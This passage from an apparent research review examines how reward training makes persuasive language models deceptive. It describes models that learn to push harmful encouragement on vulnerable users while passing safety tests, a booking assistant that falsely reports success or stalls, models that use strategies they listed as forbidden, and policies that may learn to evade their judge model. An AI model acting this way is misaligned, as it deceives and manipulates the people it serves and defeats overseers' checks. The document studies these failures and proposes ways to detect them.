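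Using reinforcement learning to lower a seller model's deception score over whole conversations reduced it to 0.11, from 0.49 for a standard model of the same size, a drop of 77.6%. The average task reward also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. A model that had only imitated filtered conversations scored 0.25 for deception and kept a task reward of 0.52, so reinforcement learning reduced deception further but also lowered task reward more. To check for deception in conversations with people, designers could ask them a few factual questions before and after, but this only works for facts the designers thought to list.

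### Pressure on susceptible people

Persuaders can also learn to treat vulnerable listeners differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice. A minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings for encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

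The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows that such targeting can arise but doesn't measure how often it would with real users. The behaviour was also hard to notice. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity barely changed after training. Someone reading 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Using safety examples for up to 75% of the training data did little to stop the behaviour but improved the test scores.

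Williams and colleagues also used a more revealing check. They gave the model two conversations that differed only in the description of the user. Designers of a persuader could do this with listeners described as lonely, in debt or easily led, and compare the messages it writes.

Developers could also ask real listeners whether they felt free to refuse, and reduce the reward if they did not. This would catch open pressure but miss covert manipulation, which listeners do not notice. Listeners can even rate a misleading persuader more favourably. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the model as more collaborative and informative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

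### Agreeable talk that never reaches a decision

A persuader can earn good ratings by avoiding situations that might disappoint the listener. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant whose booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but talked users out of booking more often.

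Rewarding a persuader for a listener's warmth or stated openness could have a similar effect. The sign is that ratings rise and conversations get longer, but the share of listeners who reach a decision does not increase.

Designers can check for stalling by setting a turn limit and recording what each listener then does. They should count a clear refusal as a decision, or the check will reward the persuader for pressuring listeners. Penalising the policy for each extra turn also discourages stalling, but it may lead the persuader to ask for money before it has answered the listener's questions.

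### Penalties and independent checks

Wei and colleagues compared several remedies on their prosecutor models. Describing the acceptable and unacceptable strategies in the prompt reduced misconduct by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one before training. Training the models to imitate conversations without misconduct helped more, but reinforcement learning with belief as the only reward removed much of the benefit. Sometimes a model listed the prohibited strategies in its written reasoning and then used them in its message.

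Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each type of misconduct that a judge found. Over 200 steps, the average number of types per conversation fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. It fell by 72% and 61% when the models had first imitated clean conversations by GPT-5.4-mini. In these imitation-trained models, the change in the juror's belief still grew by 31% and 49%, but this was less than half the growth from training without any penalty, which was about 76% and 132%.

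The penalty reduced coercion more than falsehood, possibly because it counted each type of misconduct only once, so cutting invented claims from six to one did not lower the penalty. A penalty for each invented claim would reward partial improvement.

The same language model played the juror, judged misconduct during training and measured it in the final test. The policy may therefore have learned partly to avoid detection by that model. A judge not used in training would help to settle this, as in the rubric studies, but it would need to come from a different developer and to check for types of misconduct that were not on the training list.

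Human reviewers can catch problems that nobody thought to measure, if their employers listen to them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

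OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users also liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' response. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and said that launching it had been the wrong decision. The user trial could not have exposed the problem, because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged.

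OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over such concerns even when the metrics look good. People reviewing a persuasive model could start with the conversations that received the highest rewards, since errors in the reward are likely to be most common there. A conversation in which the participant gives the whole bonus after one warm message and no facts is worth checking closely.
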